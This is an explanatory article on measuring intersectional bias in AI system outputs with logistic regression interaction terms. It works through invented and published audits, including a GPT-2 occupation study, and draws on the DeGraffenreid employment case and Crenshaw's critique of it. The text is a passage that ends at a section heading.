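# Logistic regression with interaction terms for measuring intersectional bias in model outputs

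## Log-odds, dummy variables and the interaction term

Logistic regression models how the probability of an outcome with two possible values, such as yes or no, varies with the characteristics of each case. Auditors of AI systems use it because many outputs take this form, such as whether a chatbot refuses a request or a screening tool recommends an applicant. They give a system inputs that differ in protected attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, and compare the outputs. When they vary two attributes at once, they can include an interaction term in the regression. Its coefficient measures how far the result for a combination, such as Black women, differs from the result expected if the separate effects of the two attributes added up.

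Checking each attribute alone can miss a bias. If a system favours minority men and penalises minority women by the same amount, a comparison by ethnicity averages the two groups and finds nothing. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model for medical text. The model's associations with the word "agitated" ran in opposite directions within minority groups, and a comparison by race alone would have missed this. People who hold two identities may also face a harm larger than the two separate harms together, a concern that goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Most audits still examine one identity at a time, according to Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) in *LLM GerryMandering*.

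### Odds, log-odds and dummy variables

The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p). UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* gives the example of an event with probability 0.8, which has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four successes for every failure. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 1.386 for a probability of 0.8, zero for 0.5, and −1.386 for 0.2.

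Logistic regression uses log-odds because a regression adds coefficients together, and the sum can fall below 0 or exceed 1, which a probability cannot. Log-odds have no such limits, so any sum of coefficients converts back into a valid probability. The choice of scale matters for interactions, since effects that add up exactly in log-odds generally do not add up in percentage points.

An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The difference between two groups' log-odds is the logarithm of their odds ratio, so exponentiating a logistic regression coefficient gives an odds ratio. Odds ratios are easy to mistake for ratios of probabilities. A group with a 30% "yes" rate is 1.5 times as likely to get a "yes" as a group with a 20% rate, but the odds ratio between them is 1.71.

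Group membership enters the regression through dummy variables, which are 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The group for which all dummies are 0 is the reference group. Penn State's course notes *Binary Logistic Regression* have an example with one dummy, which is 1 for students with at least one parent who smoked and 0 for students whose parents did not smoke. In the first group, 816 of 4,019 students smoked; in the reference group, 188 of 1,356 did. The constant is the log-odds of smoking in the reference group, ln(188/1,168) = −1.83. The coefficient on the dummy is the difference in log-odds between the two groups, +0.46, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.58. An attribute with four values needs three dummies, one for each value except the reference.

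### Four coefficients for four cells

With two attributes of two values each, there are four cells, meaning four combinations of attribute values. Taking majority men as the reference group, the auditor fits

logit(p) = b0 + b1·Woman + b2·Minority + b3·Woman·Minority

where p is the probability of a "yes". The product Woman·Minority equals 1 only for minority women, so b3 enters the formula for that cell alone.

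- **Majority men:** both dummies are 0, and the log-odds are b0.
- **Majority women:** the log-odds are b0 + b1, so b1 is the effect of gender among majority applicants.
- **Minority men:** the log-odds are b0 + b2, so b2 is the effect of ethnicity among men.
- **Minority women:** the log-odds are b0 + b1 + b2 + b3. The first three terms make up the additive prediction, and b3, the interaction, is whatever separates that prediction from the observed result.

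The interaction coefficient b3 can also be read as a difference between two effects, which is often more useful. The effect of gender is b1 + b3 among minority applicants and b1 among majority applicants, so b3 is the difference between the two. By the same algebra, b3 is also the difference between the ethnicity effect among women and the ethnicity effect among men. Ding (2024) explains in *Linear Model and Extensions* that the exponential of b3 is a ratio of two odds ratios.

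With 0/1 dummies, the coefficient b1, which regression software labels "Woman", is a simple effect: the effect of gender where the ethnicity dummy is 0. Researchers often misread such coefficients as general effects. Matt Golder, Thomas Brambor and William Roberts Clark reviewed articles with interaction models in three leading political science journals from 1998 to 2002. Of the 101 they coded on this point, 63 treated these coefficients as unconditional effects.

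An auditor who wants the average gender effect across both ethnicities can code the dummies as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. Ding shows that b1 then becomes the average of the two gender effects, while b3 stays the same. Swapping the reference group changes which simple effects the software prints and can flip the sign of b3.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot whether a benefits claim needs a fraud check, where "yes" is the unwelcome answer. The auditor writes 4,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of four groups. The chatbot answers "yes" for 20% of majority men and for 30% of each of the other three groups.

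| Cell | "Yes" | "No" | Odds | Log-odds | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority men | 200 | 800 | 0.250 | −1.386 | b0 |
| Majority women | 300 | 700 | 0.429 | −0.847 | b0 + b1 |
| Minority men | 300 | 700 | 0.429 | −0.847 | b0 + b2 |
| Minority women | 300 | 700 | 0.429 | −0.847 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 |

The constant b0 is −1.386. Majority women have log-odds of −0.847, so b1 = −0.847 − (−1.386) = +0.539, an odds ratio of 1.71. The same subtraction for minority men gives b2 = +0.539.

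If the two effects added up, minority women would have log-odds of −1.386 + 0.539 + 0.539 = −0.308, or odds of 0.735 and a probability of 42.4%. The observed rate is 30%, with log-odds of −0.847, so b3 = −0.847 − (−0.308) = −0.539. The odds ratio is 0.58, so the odds of a fraud check for minority women are 58% of what they would be if the effects added up.

The interaction coefficient is negative because the second attribute adds nothing once the first is present. The effect of gender among minority applicants is b1 + b3 = 0, an odds ratio of 1.00, compared with 1.71 among majority applicants. The chatbot still sends minority women to a fraud check ten percentage points more often than majority men. A chatbot that sent everyone except majority men to a fraud check at the same higher rate would produce exactly these numbers.

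The model has four coefficients and the data have four rates, so the coefficients can always reproduce every rate exactly. Statisticians call such a model saturated. Its deviance, a standard measure of the gap between a model and the data, is zero, as Penn State shows for the smoking example, where two coefficients describe two rates. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right. The regression restates the four percentages in another form, and an auditor can recompute each coefficient from the table by subtraction, without fitting the model.

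A model can also be saturated when an attribute has more than two values. Two genders and four ethnicities give eight cells, and the full model has eight coefficients, made up of a constant, one for gender, three for ethnicity and three for the interactions. The regression does more than restate the cell rates when the auditor adds further variables, such as the wording of the prompt, or leaves some coefficients out. Even for a saturated model, the software also reports standard errors.

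### How precise the interaction is

A standard error indicates how much an estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the whole audit with new prompts. For a log odds ratio it comes straight from the counts. CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio* gives the variance as the sum of one over each of the four counts involved. For b1 those are the "yes" and "no" answers for majority men and majority women:

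1/200 + 1/800 + 1/300 + 1/700 = 0.0110, and the square root is 0.105.

The interaction compares all four cells, so its variance is the sum of the reciprocals of all eight counts. The other two cells each add 1/300 + 1/700, which raises the total to 0.0205 and gives a standard error of 0.143.

The smallest counts have the most effect on the standard error because each count enters as a reciprocal. A UCLA teaching example uses data on 580 schools to model whether a school is "high quality" from its teachers' credentials and the parents' education. The interaction has a standard error of 0.53 despite the fairly large sample. The printed rates and standard errors imply that one cell held only 9 high-quality schools out of 172 and another 10 out of 84. An audit has the same problem when the system almost never gives one of the answers. If a cell contains no "yes" answers, its log-odds are minus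 infinity, and a common fix is to add one half to every count.

The Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error. For the interaction in the invented audit, this gives −0.539/0.143 = −3.76. If the true interaction were zero, a value beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as extreme as −3.76 about twice in ten thousand. Some software reports the equivalent squared statistic, 14.1, and compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, where the 5% threshold is 3.84. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from −0.82 to −0.26, or from 0.44 to 0.77 as an odds ratio.

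If the audit had the same rates but only 250 prompts per cell, all standard errors would double. The gender effect among majority applicants would still be significant, at 2.57 standard errors from zero, and the effect among minority applicants would still be zero. The interaction, however, would be only 1.88 standard errors from zero, which is not significant at the 5% level. The audit would then not support the claim that the chatbot discriminates by gender among majority applicants but not among minority applicants, even though one effect is significant and the other is not, because that claim depends on the difference between the two effects, which the interaction term measures.

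The same point helps with published audits that give one odds ratio per group and no interaction. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives a formula for recovering each standard error from a 95% confidence interval by subtracting the logarithm of the lower end from that of the upper end and dividing by 3.92. If the groups are independent, the standard error of the difference between the log odds ratios is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With the full 1,000 prompts, the two gender effects have standard errors of 0.105 and 0.098, which combine to 0.143 again.

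### Why interactions are hard to detect

Andrew Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that, in a balanced experiment, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect. By the same arithmetic, it is about 1.4 times that of a simple effect. In the invented audit the ratio is 1.37, because the majority men's log-odds are estimated a little less precisely than the rest. Gelman then supposes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, as when a treatment works somewhat better in one group than in another. Relative to its standard error, the interaction is then a quarter as large as the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many observations.

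A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. The interaction estimates that do reach significance in such a study exaggerate the true effect more than threefold on average, because an estimate must be much larger than the true effect to reach significance.

The factor of 16 depends, as Gelman says, on the assumed size of the interaction. If the interaction is as large as the average effect, the factor falls to 4. If one group has an effect and the other has none, the interaction is twice the average effect and needs no extra data. The invented audit is an example of this last case. Its average gender effect is +0.27 with a standard error of 0.072, and the interaction is twice that size with twice the standard error, so both are 3.76 standard errors from zero. An auditor who expects a bias to be only somewhat stronger for one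 group should plan for a much larger sample than this example suggests.

### Leaving the interaction out

A regression without the product term, logit(p) = b0 + b1·Woman + b2·Minority, assumes that gender has the same effect in both ethnic groups. Fitted to the invented audit, it gives a coefficient of +0.252 for each attribute, an odds ratio of 1.29. For gender, this falls between the observed odds ratios of 1.71 among majority applicants and 1.00 among minority applicants. The fitted rates are 22.6% for majority men, 27.4% for majority women and minority men, and 32.6% for minority women. The model therefore makes minority women look worst off, although their observed rate is the same as that of majority women and minority men.

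The 32.6% differs from the additive prediction of 42.4% because the two use different data. The additive prediction adds the two simple effects estimated from the other three cells, without using the result for minority women. The regression without an interaction uses all four cells and spreads the misfit among them. Both figures assume additivity, so an audit that reports a departure from "the additive model" should specify which one it means.

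The distortion is larger in the school data. Without an interaction term, UCLA finds an odds ratio of 15.4 for teachers' credentials. With the term, the odds ratio is 27 where parents have little education and 7.4 where they have much. The coefficient on parents' education also changes from −0.17 to +0.90, though neither value differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

The opposite omission, keeping the product and dropping the separate terms, is worse. Fitting logit(p) = b0 + b3·Woman·Minority to the invented audit makes the reference group everyone who is not a minority woman. Their pooled rate is 26.7%, so b3 is +0.16 and significant at the 5% level. The coefficient changes from negative to positive because it now compares minority women with everyone else and no longer measures an interaction. Golder advises including all the separate terms whenever the product is in the model,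 but 49 of the 156 analyses in the political science survey did not.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Comparing the two nested models gives a second test. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the answers that actually occurred, and fitting a logistic regression means finding the coefficients that maximize it. Adding an interaction can never lower this maximum. The likelihood-ratio test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the interaction. By Wilks' theorem, if the true interaction is zero, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient added.

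For the invented audit, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 14.2, and the Wald test gives 14.1. For the schools, the log-likelihood rises from −290.89 to −287.98, giving a likelihood-ratio statistic of 5.83, compared with a squared Wald statistic of 5.92. The two tests usually agree this closely in large samples but can differ more when some cells have very few "yes" answers. The likelihood-ratio test is also convenient when an attribute has several values. With two genders and four ethnicities, a single comparison tests all three interaction coefficients, on three degrees of freedom.

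Both tests assume that the observations are independent, and audits often break this assumption. If the 1,000 prompts in a cell come from ten templates run a hundred times each, answers to the same template will tend to agree, and they carry less information than answers to a thousand different prompts. Using the same ten templates in every cell has the opposite effect, because some of the variation between templates cancels out of the comparison. The simple formula can therefore give a standard error that is too small or too large. One remedy is a mixed model, which adds a random term for each cluster of related observations. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses one for the log-odds that a language model refuses a request, with interactions between each pair of three variables, which are the user's race, the topic, and whether the signal of identity is implicit. This model has no three-way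 interaction, so it is not saturated, and its fitted refusal rates need not match the observed ones.

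## The General Motors layoffs and what an intersectional claim says

The claim that two protected attributes can combine into a harm that neither explains alone comes from American employment law. In June 1975 a group of Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. The union contract required the company to lay off the newest workers first. The women argued that this rule fell hardest on Black women because General Motors had shut them out for years. They sued on behalf of Black women as a group under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex.

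### Who worked at the plant

The hiring history comes mostly from the 1977 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Until May 1970 General Motors kept women off the assembly line except where it could send them home after nine hours, citing Missouri laws that limited women's working day. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none were Black. Once the company began to disregard those laws, it hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

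In January 1974, during a recession, the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. It laid off everyone hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman in production. The janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job. On these figures, about 99% of the plant's 155 Black women lost their jobs, compared with about 24% of everyone else.

That gap is very large, but it compares Black women with the other three groups pooled, so it cannot separate the effects of sex, race and their interaction. To separate them, the court would have needed individual layoff rates for white women, Black men and white men. The trial court's ruling contains no hiring figures for Black men, and it mentions white women only indirectly, through the company's statement that it had employed women for years.

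### Why the court refused the combined claim

Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div* (1976) that the women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". He had found no earlier decision that treated Black women as a protected class. He thought combining the two grounds would create a "super-remedy" that went beyond what Congress intended.

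He then considered each ground separately. General Motors had hired women before 1964, so he concluded that the seniority system did not carry forward any past sex discrimination. He also relied on the Missouri law and on a 1973 settlement between the company and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He rejected as conclusory some plaintiffs' statements that they never applied in the 1960s because they knew the company would discriminate against them.

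The judge accepted that the women had a race claim, but he told them to join *Mosley*, a broad race discrimination suit that another group of workers already had pending against the same company. The women's lawyers objected that theirs was not purely a race case. The judge replied that new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", would open Pandora's box.

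The judge in *Mosley* refused to merge the two cases. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept Wangelin's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of his decision on other grounds and sent the rest back. The *Mosley* plaintiffs later won part of their own case, in which the court never considered the seniority system.

In regression terms, with white men as the reference group, the judge considered the two separate coefficients and excluded the product term. The hiring of white women is evidence about b1, the effect of sex among white workers. A race suit based on the treatment of Black men would provide evidence about b2. Neither shows what happened to Black women, because b3 can take any value regardless of b1 and b2.

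### Crenshaw's argument

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, similarly argued that the approach in *DeGraffenreid* defines sex discrimination by white women's experiences and race discrimination by Black men's. Under that approach, Black women are protected only where their experience matches one or the other. She wrote that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

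She also noted that a white man who brings a reverse discrimination suit combines race and sex too, since white women do not share his race complaint and Black men do not share his sex complaint. She knew of no court that had rejected a white man's suit for combining the two. Black women look like a compound class, she argued, only to someone who treats white men as the norm. An auditor who makes white men the reference group adopts the same convention, so the regression needs one term for white men and four for Black women.

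Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident may involve cars from one direction or from several. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. Sometimes they experience discrimination "as Black women", which is not the sum of the two and is the only case that needs an interaction term.

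Courts could also err by treating Black women as too different from other women. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let the plaintiff represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. It also limited her to statistics on Black women. There were so few in the relevant jobs that promoting two of them would have brought the company up to the expected number, and the court found no prima facie case of discrimination. An auditor has the same difficulty when a cell contains very few observations.

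### The case for an interaction term

Many scholars of intersectionality hold that a regression with an interaction term cannot test claims like Crenshaw's. Block, Golder and Golder (2023), in *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, reply that it is the only test for a large class of such claims. Theorists broadly agree that the effects of race, gender and similar categories are inseparable, but the paper treats this as a factual claim that can be false in a particular setting, where an outcome may depend on gender alone, race alone, or each separately.

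Testing an intersectional claim requires data on all four groups, including the privileged ones. In the invented chatbot audit, ethnicity and gender interact because the rate differs by ethnicity among men but not among women. A study of women alone would find no difference and might conclude that there is no interaction. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and infer an interaction from a difference among women. In the regression without a product term, minority women have a higher fitted rate than majority women, yet the interaction is zero by construction.

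An auditor can also leave out the product and give each group a dummy variable of its own. Block, Golder and Golder call this an alternative form of the same model, and the arithmetic bears them out. With majority men as the reference group, majority women, minority men and minority women each get a coefficient of +0.539, since all three have a rate of 30% against 20%. The interaction is the coefficient for minority women minus the other two:

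0.539 − 0.539 − 0.539 = −0.539.

The same 4,000 answers yield +0.539 for a dummy labelled "minority women" and −0.539 for the product Woman·Minority. The first coefficient measures how minority women differ from majority men, and the second measures how they differ from the additive prediction. A reader who confuses the two gets the sign of the interaction wrong, which is a good reason for audits to print the formula as well as the label.

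The three authors sum up their position as "no interaction effect, no intersectionality", but they do not accept that an interaction effect always implies intersectionality. By their count, two attributes with two values each can intersect in fifteen ways, and a particular theory usually predicts only one of them. One way to arrive at fifteen is to fix the sign of the interaction, say positive. The effect of gender must then be higher in the minority group than in the majority, which leaves five patterns of sign, with the majority listed first: negative in both groups, negative then zero, negative then positive, zero then positive, and positive in both. Ethnicity has the same five. If both attributes can have the same pattern, and it doesn't matter which attribute has which, there are fifteen pairs.

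They therefore ask researchers to make five predictions before looking at the results, which Matt Golder sets out on his website. Four concern the simple effects of gender in each ethnic group and of ethnicity in each gender. The fifth is whether the effect of one attribute grows or shrinks with the other. A theory that minority women suffer more than the sum of two biases should predict a positive interaction in the fraud-check audit, where "yes" is the unwelcome answer. The audit found a significant negative interaction, which contradicts the theory, but an auditor who looked only at the significance test would count it as support.

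### Scholars who reject the test

Hancock (2007), in *When Multiplication Doesn't Equal Quick Addition*, separates research that treats race and gender as independent factors from research that is properly intersectional. She places regressions with interaction terms in the first group, mainly because they assume that the relationship between the categories is fixed in advance and treat each category as static and its members as alike.

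The complaint about a fixed relationship is hard to sustain against a saturated model, because the data determine the interaction. Hancock wants the relationship between categories to be an open empirical question, and estimating the product term in a single audit treats it as one. Her objection is stronger for large surveys, where using one coefficient for a whole country means assuming that race works the same way in every city and state.

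Hancock's objection to uniform categories is more serious. Her example is American schools, where officials overlook the needs of Laotian, Cambodian and Vietnamese American children because they apply a stereotype about East Asians to them. A regression with a dummy for "Asian" would repeat the error, and an interaction with gender would not correct it. Adding attributes helps only up to a point, since four attributes with three values each make 81 cells, and 4,000 prompts would leave about 49 per cell. Hancock suggests collecting data differently and using fuzzy-set methods, in which a person can belong to a category to a degree.

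Others object to the idea of separate effects. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, uses "intersectionality" to include perspectives that completely reject the separability of categories. The psychologist Lisa Bowleg has interviewed Black gay and bisexual men about their identities, and one image from that work is of a blended cake whose ingredients can't be taken out again. On this view, b1 and b2 do not describe anything real, so the additive prediction built from them is not a baseline, and neither departure from it nor agreement with it is meaningful.

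The disagreement is about whether inseparability is a hypothesis or a premise. Block, Golder and Golder need it to be a hypothesis, because only then can data count against it. Someone who holds it as a premise would conclude from an interaction of zero that the regression is the wrong tool, and no audit could settle the matter.

The narrower reading is usually enough for audits of AI systems. The auditor writes the identity into the prompt and records how the system responds, so the auditor decides how static the categories are. The interaction term does not measure what it is like to be a Black woman or how institutions shaped the training data. Critics of fairness research often complain that technical papers neglect those institutions.

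### Harm that simply adds up

The doubly disadvantaged group can fare worst even when the interaction is zero. Suppose the invented chatbot had sent 20% of majority men, 30% of majority women, 30% of minority men and 42.4% of minority women to a fraud check. The interaction would be zero, because 42.4% is the additive prediction. Minority women would still face a fraud check more often than any other group, and more than twice as often as majority men. In the audit as first described, where the interaction is strongly negative, their rate is only 30%. An auditor who ranked chatbots by the size of the interaction would rank the zero-interaction chatbot as harmless, although it sends more minority women to a fraud check.

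Crenshaw's "double-discrimination" is this additive case, and she counted it among the injuries the law should recognise. It would also have been a problem under Wangelin's rule, because the women would have had to win separate race and sex claims over a single layoff.

### Fairness metrics and the source of a gap

Computer scientists have proposed many metrics of "intersectional fairness". Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, asked whether these metrics distinguish an interaction from two biases that are added together. They simulated loan decisions for 10,000 people at a time, split evenly by gender and by race, and built in a known kind of bias. The table gives the strength of each bias and its nearest match in Crenshaw's account.

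| Scenario | Gender | Race | Interaction | Crenshaw's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | As white women experience it |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | "Double-discrimination" |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | "As Black women" |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | Both of the last two |

The researchers computed four metrics on each dataset. All four were close to zero without bias. The scores rose from the single-axis scenario to the intersectional, the multiple and the compounded one, so two additive biases scored higher than a pure interaction. The scores also rose steadily as either the additive biases or the interaction increased.

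The formulas show why the scores cannot be used to tell the two apart. One of the metrics, demographic disparity, is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group's approval rate to the highest group's. With approval rates of 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%, the effects add up exactly in percentage points, and the score is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. With rates of 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, only one combination stands out, but the score is still 0.5. The metric ignores the two middle groups, whose rates are needed to calculate the additive prediction.

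The finding that additive bias scores higher is less secure. The strengths in the table are not matched across scenarios, and Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset only once, so the order could change with other settings. Their definitions also don't match their data. They define intersectional discrimination as a non-zero interaction with zero average effects of gender and of race. With groups of equal size, that is possible only if Black women have the same rate as white men, and white women the same rate as Black men, which is not what Crenshaw described. The simulated intersectional bias instead applies to only one combination, which also moves the averages for women and for Black people, so by the paper's own definitions it is compounded discrimination. The zeros in the table are simple effects, but the definition requires the average effects to be zero.

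The researchers also trained a logistic regression on each dataset to predict the loan decisions. Here the regression was the system under audit. It was about 94% accurate in every scenario, yet its predictions scored higher than the original decisions on most metrics when the data contained additive bias. Some metrics showed disparity even for the model trained on unbiased data.

Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that split a disparity into its sources. A simpler step is for an audit to publish the four group rates used to measure the disparity, since these also determine the interaction. Readers can then work out both the size of the gap and how much of it the separate effects explain.

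## GPT-2 and occupations: 262 logistic regressions

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a student society at Oxford, is an early and unusually thorough application of the regression to generated text. The researchers had GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, complete 396,000 sentences about people's jobs. They then fitted 262 logistic regressions with interaction terms, one for each common job within each type of identity. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, because it was the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

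GPT-2 is an old model that continues whatever text it receives. It was not trained to follow or refuse instructions, so its stereotypes are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study is still worth working through because the researchers published their equation, the size of each cell and many of the rates, which is enough to recompute some coefficients by hand and check what the headline figures mean.

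### From prompts to job counts

Every prompt had the form "The [X][Y] works as a ...", where Y was "man" or "woman". X was either blank or a label for ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic, white), religion (Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim), sexuality (straight, and gay for men or lesbian for women) or politics (conservative, liberal). GPT-2 completed each of the 28 prompts 7,000 times at its default settings, which gave 196,000 sentences.

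The other 200,000 sentences started with a first name instead of the label. Kirk and colleagues ran no regressions on these, because every name suggests both a gender and a region of the world, so none could serve as a neutral baseline. The regressions therefore use fewer than half of the 396,000 completions.

The program Stanford CoreNLP picked out the job titles. It found none in 10.6% of the sentences with identity labels, partly because it did not recognise answers such as "volunteer". The share of sentences lost this way was similar across groups. A sentence with two jobs counted twice. The researchers merged "nurse practitioner" into "nurse" but kept "waiter" and "waitress" as separate jobs, each almost exclusive to one gender. Part of the strong gender effect in the regressions therefore comes from English having gendered words for the same occupation. "Waitress" was the most common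 job for women in the plain prompts, at 14%.

GPT-2 mentioned many jobs only a handful of times, so for each type of identity the researchers dropped any job that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of the completions. For ethnicity, with 56,000 completions, the cut-off was 140 mentions. The jobs above the cut-off account for just over 80% of the answers. There were 55 for ethnicity, 64 for religion, 72 for sexuality and 71 for politics, and each had its own regression, making 262 in total.

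### The equation

For each job, the published model is

logit(p) = β0 + β1·Woman + Σ γc·Categoryc + Σ δc·(Categoryc·Woman)

where p is the probability that a completion names the job and c runs over the labels of one type, such as the four ethnicities. (The paper adds an error term, which a logistic regression does not need, since the randomness is already in the yes-or-no outcome.) The reference group is the plain "man", with no label.

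An ethnicity regression has ten cells, because the plain prompts count as a fifth "ethnicity", and it has ten coefficients. It is saturated, and so are the others, with twelve cells for religion and six each for sexuality and politics. Each coefficient is therefore a comparison between two or four specific prompts:

- β1 compares "woman" with "man".
- γ for Black compares "Black man" with "man".
- δ for Black is the gap between "Black woman" and "Black man" minus the gap between "woman" and "man".

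The main results are the number of times these coefficients were significant at p < 0.05 and the average gain in pseudo-R², a measure of fit.

| Regressions | Jobs | Woman dummy significant | Interactions significant | Gain from woman dummy (points) | Gain from interactions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity | 55 | 71% | 30% | 3.22 | 0.40 |
| Religion | 64 | 61% | 26% | 3.31 | 0.39 |
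| Sexuality | 72 | 61% | 31% | 3.36 | 0.45 |
| Politics | 71 | 59% | 27% | 3.47 | 0.46 |

In a saturated model, the coefficient on the woman dummy, β1, depends only on the plain "man" and "woman" prompts. Those are the same 14,000 completions in all four sets of regressions, so a job that appears in all four has the same β1 in each. The percentages can differ only because different jobs passed the cut-off or because some regressions failed. They therefore don't support Kirk and colleagues' inference that gender matters most in the ethnicity regressions and least in the political ones.

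The interactions for Hispanic and Black women were significant for 38% and 36% of jobs, compared with 29% for Asian women and 16% for white women. These percentages don't distinguish positive from negative interactions, so testing a theory about the direction of the bias requires the individual coefficients, which the researchers put online.

### Pseudo-R² and the gap between 3.3 and 0.4

In a linear regression, R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. A yes-or-no outcome has no exact equivalent, and statisticians use several substitutes under the name pseudo-R². The study uses McFadden's version:

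pseudo-R² = 1 − ln(LM)/ln(L0)

Here LM is the likelihood of the fitted model and L0 is the likelihood of a model with only a constant. The result is 0 if the predictors add nothing. It reaches 1 only if the model assigns probability 1 to every answer that occurred.

The invented fraud-check audit shows how low pseudo-R² values usually are. The log-likelihood is −2,352.7 with only a constant, −2,346.4 with ethnicity, −2,340.1 with ethnicity and gender, and −2,333.0 with the interaction added. The pseudo-R² values for the last three models are 0.27%, 0.53% and 0.84%. The final model reproduces the rate for every ethnicity-gender group exactly and still scores below 1%, because knowing that a group has a 30% rate doesn't reveal which of its members will get a "yes". A ten-point gap in the rate of fraud checks can therefore produce a pseudo-R² that looks negligible.

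McFadden's R² runs much lower than the ordinary R² from linear regression for effects of the same size, according to *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026). *A Modification of McFadden's R² for Binary and Ordinal Response Models* (2022) repeats McFadden's guideline that values between 0.2 and 0.4 represent a very good fit.

Kirk and colleagues calculated these gains by fitting three models for each job, first with the category labels alone, then with the woman dummy added, then with the interactions. Gender added about 3.3 points on average and the interactions about 0.4. The 3.3 points reflect an overall gender effect across all the labels, because the second model has no interactions. The 59–71% in the same table are significance counts that concern the plain prompts only.

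The gap means that most of the gender pattern is common to all the labels. GPT-2 predicted "nurse" more often and "mechanic" less often for women than for men, whether or not the prompt mentioned an ethnicity or a religion, and the labels changed this difference a little. Counting "waiter" and "waitress" as separate occupations probably widens the gap, since it adds to the gender effect under every label.

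The interactions are significant more than a quarter of the time, yet add little to pseudo-R², because the sample is very large. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the interactions equals twice the gain in pseudo-R² times the absolute value of ln(L0), and the 5% threshold on two degrees of freedom is 5.99. A political regression has about 37,500 usable completions. For a job with a 5% share, a gain of 0.46 percentage points gives a statistic of about 68. For a job with a 0.25% share, the same gain gives 6.0, just above the threshold.

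The share of significant interactions therefore depends heavily on how many completions the researchers generated. No two prompts give exactly the same probabilities, so many more interactions would be significant with 70,000 completions per prompt instead of 7,000. The gain in pseudo-R² would stay about the same, so it is a better measure of the model itself. In 2021, it indicated that interactions were real but mostly small.

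### One job worked through

The paper lists the five most common jobs for every group, with their shares rounded to whole percentages. "Writer" is on the list for all four political groups, so its interaction can be worked out from these shares. The table uses conservative men as the reference group, with b1 for women, b2 for liberals and b3 for the interaction.

| Cell | Share "writer" | Odds | Log-odds | Formula |
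| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative men | 5% | 0.053 | −2.944 | b0 |
| Conservative women | 5% | 0.053 | −2.944 | b0 + b1 |
| Liberal men | 10% | 0.111 | −2.197 | b0 + b2 |
| Liberal women | 7% | 0.075 | −2.587 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 |

The woman effect b1 is 0 because conservative men and women have the same share. The liberal effect b2 is −2.197 − (−2.944) = +0.75. Adding the two effects predicts a 10% share for liberal women, the same as for liberal men. The observed share is 7%, so b3 = −2.587 − (−2.197) = −0.39, an odds ratio of 0.68. The word "liberal" multiplies the odds of "writer" by 2.1 for men and by 1.4 for women, and 0.68 is the women's multiplier divided by the men's.

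With about 6,250 usable completions per prompt, the four counts of "writer" are roughly 313, 313, 625 and 438. The standard error of b3 is about 0.10, which puts the interaction 3.7 standard errors from zero. Rounding adds more uncertainty than sampling. A printed 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, and if the rounding errors in all four shares push b3 in the same direction, it could be as small as −0.05 or as large as −0.73, so its sign holds but its size is uncertain.

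The researchers' software printed different coefficients because their reference group was the plain "man". "Writer" is not among the plain man's top five jobs, and the fifth has a 3% share, so their liberal coefficient must be about +1.3 or more on the rounded figures. The conservative coefficient must be positive too, so either political label made GPT-2 more likely to call a man a writer. The interaction for liberal women hardly changes, because the plain prompts divided "writer" about evenly between men and women, as they did only two other jobs.

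### The comparison with American workers

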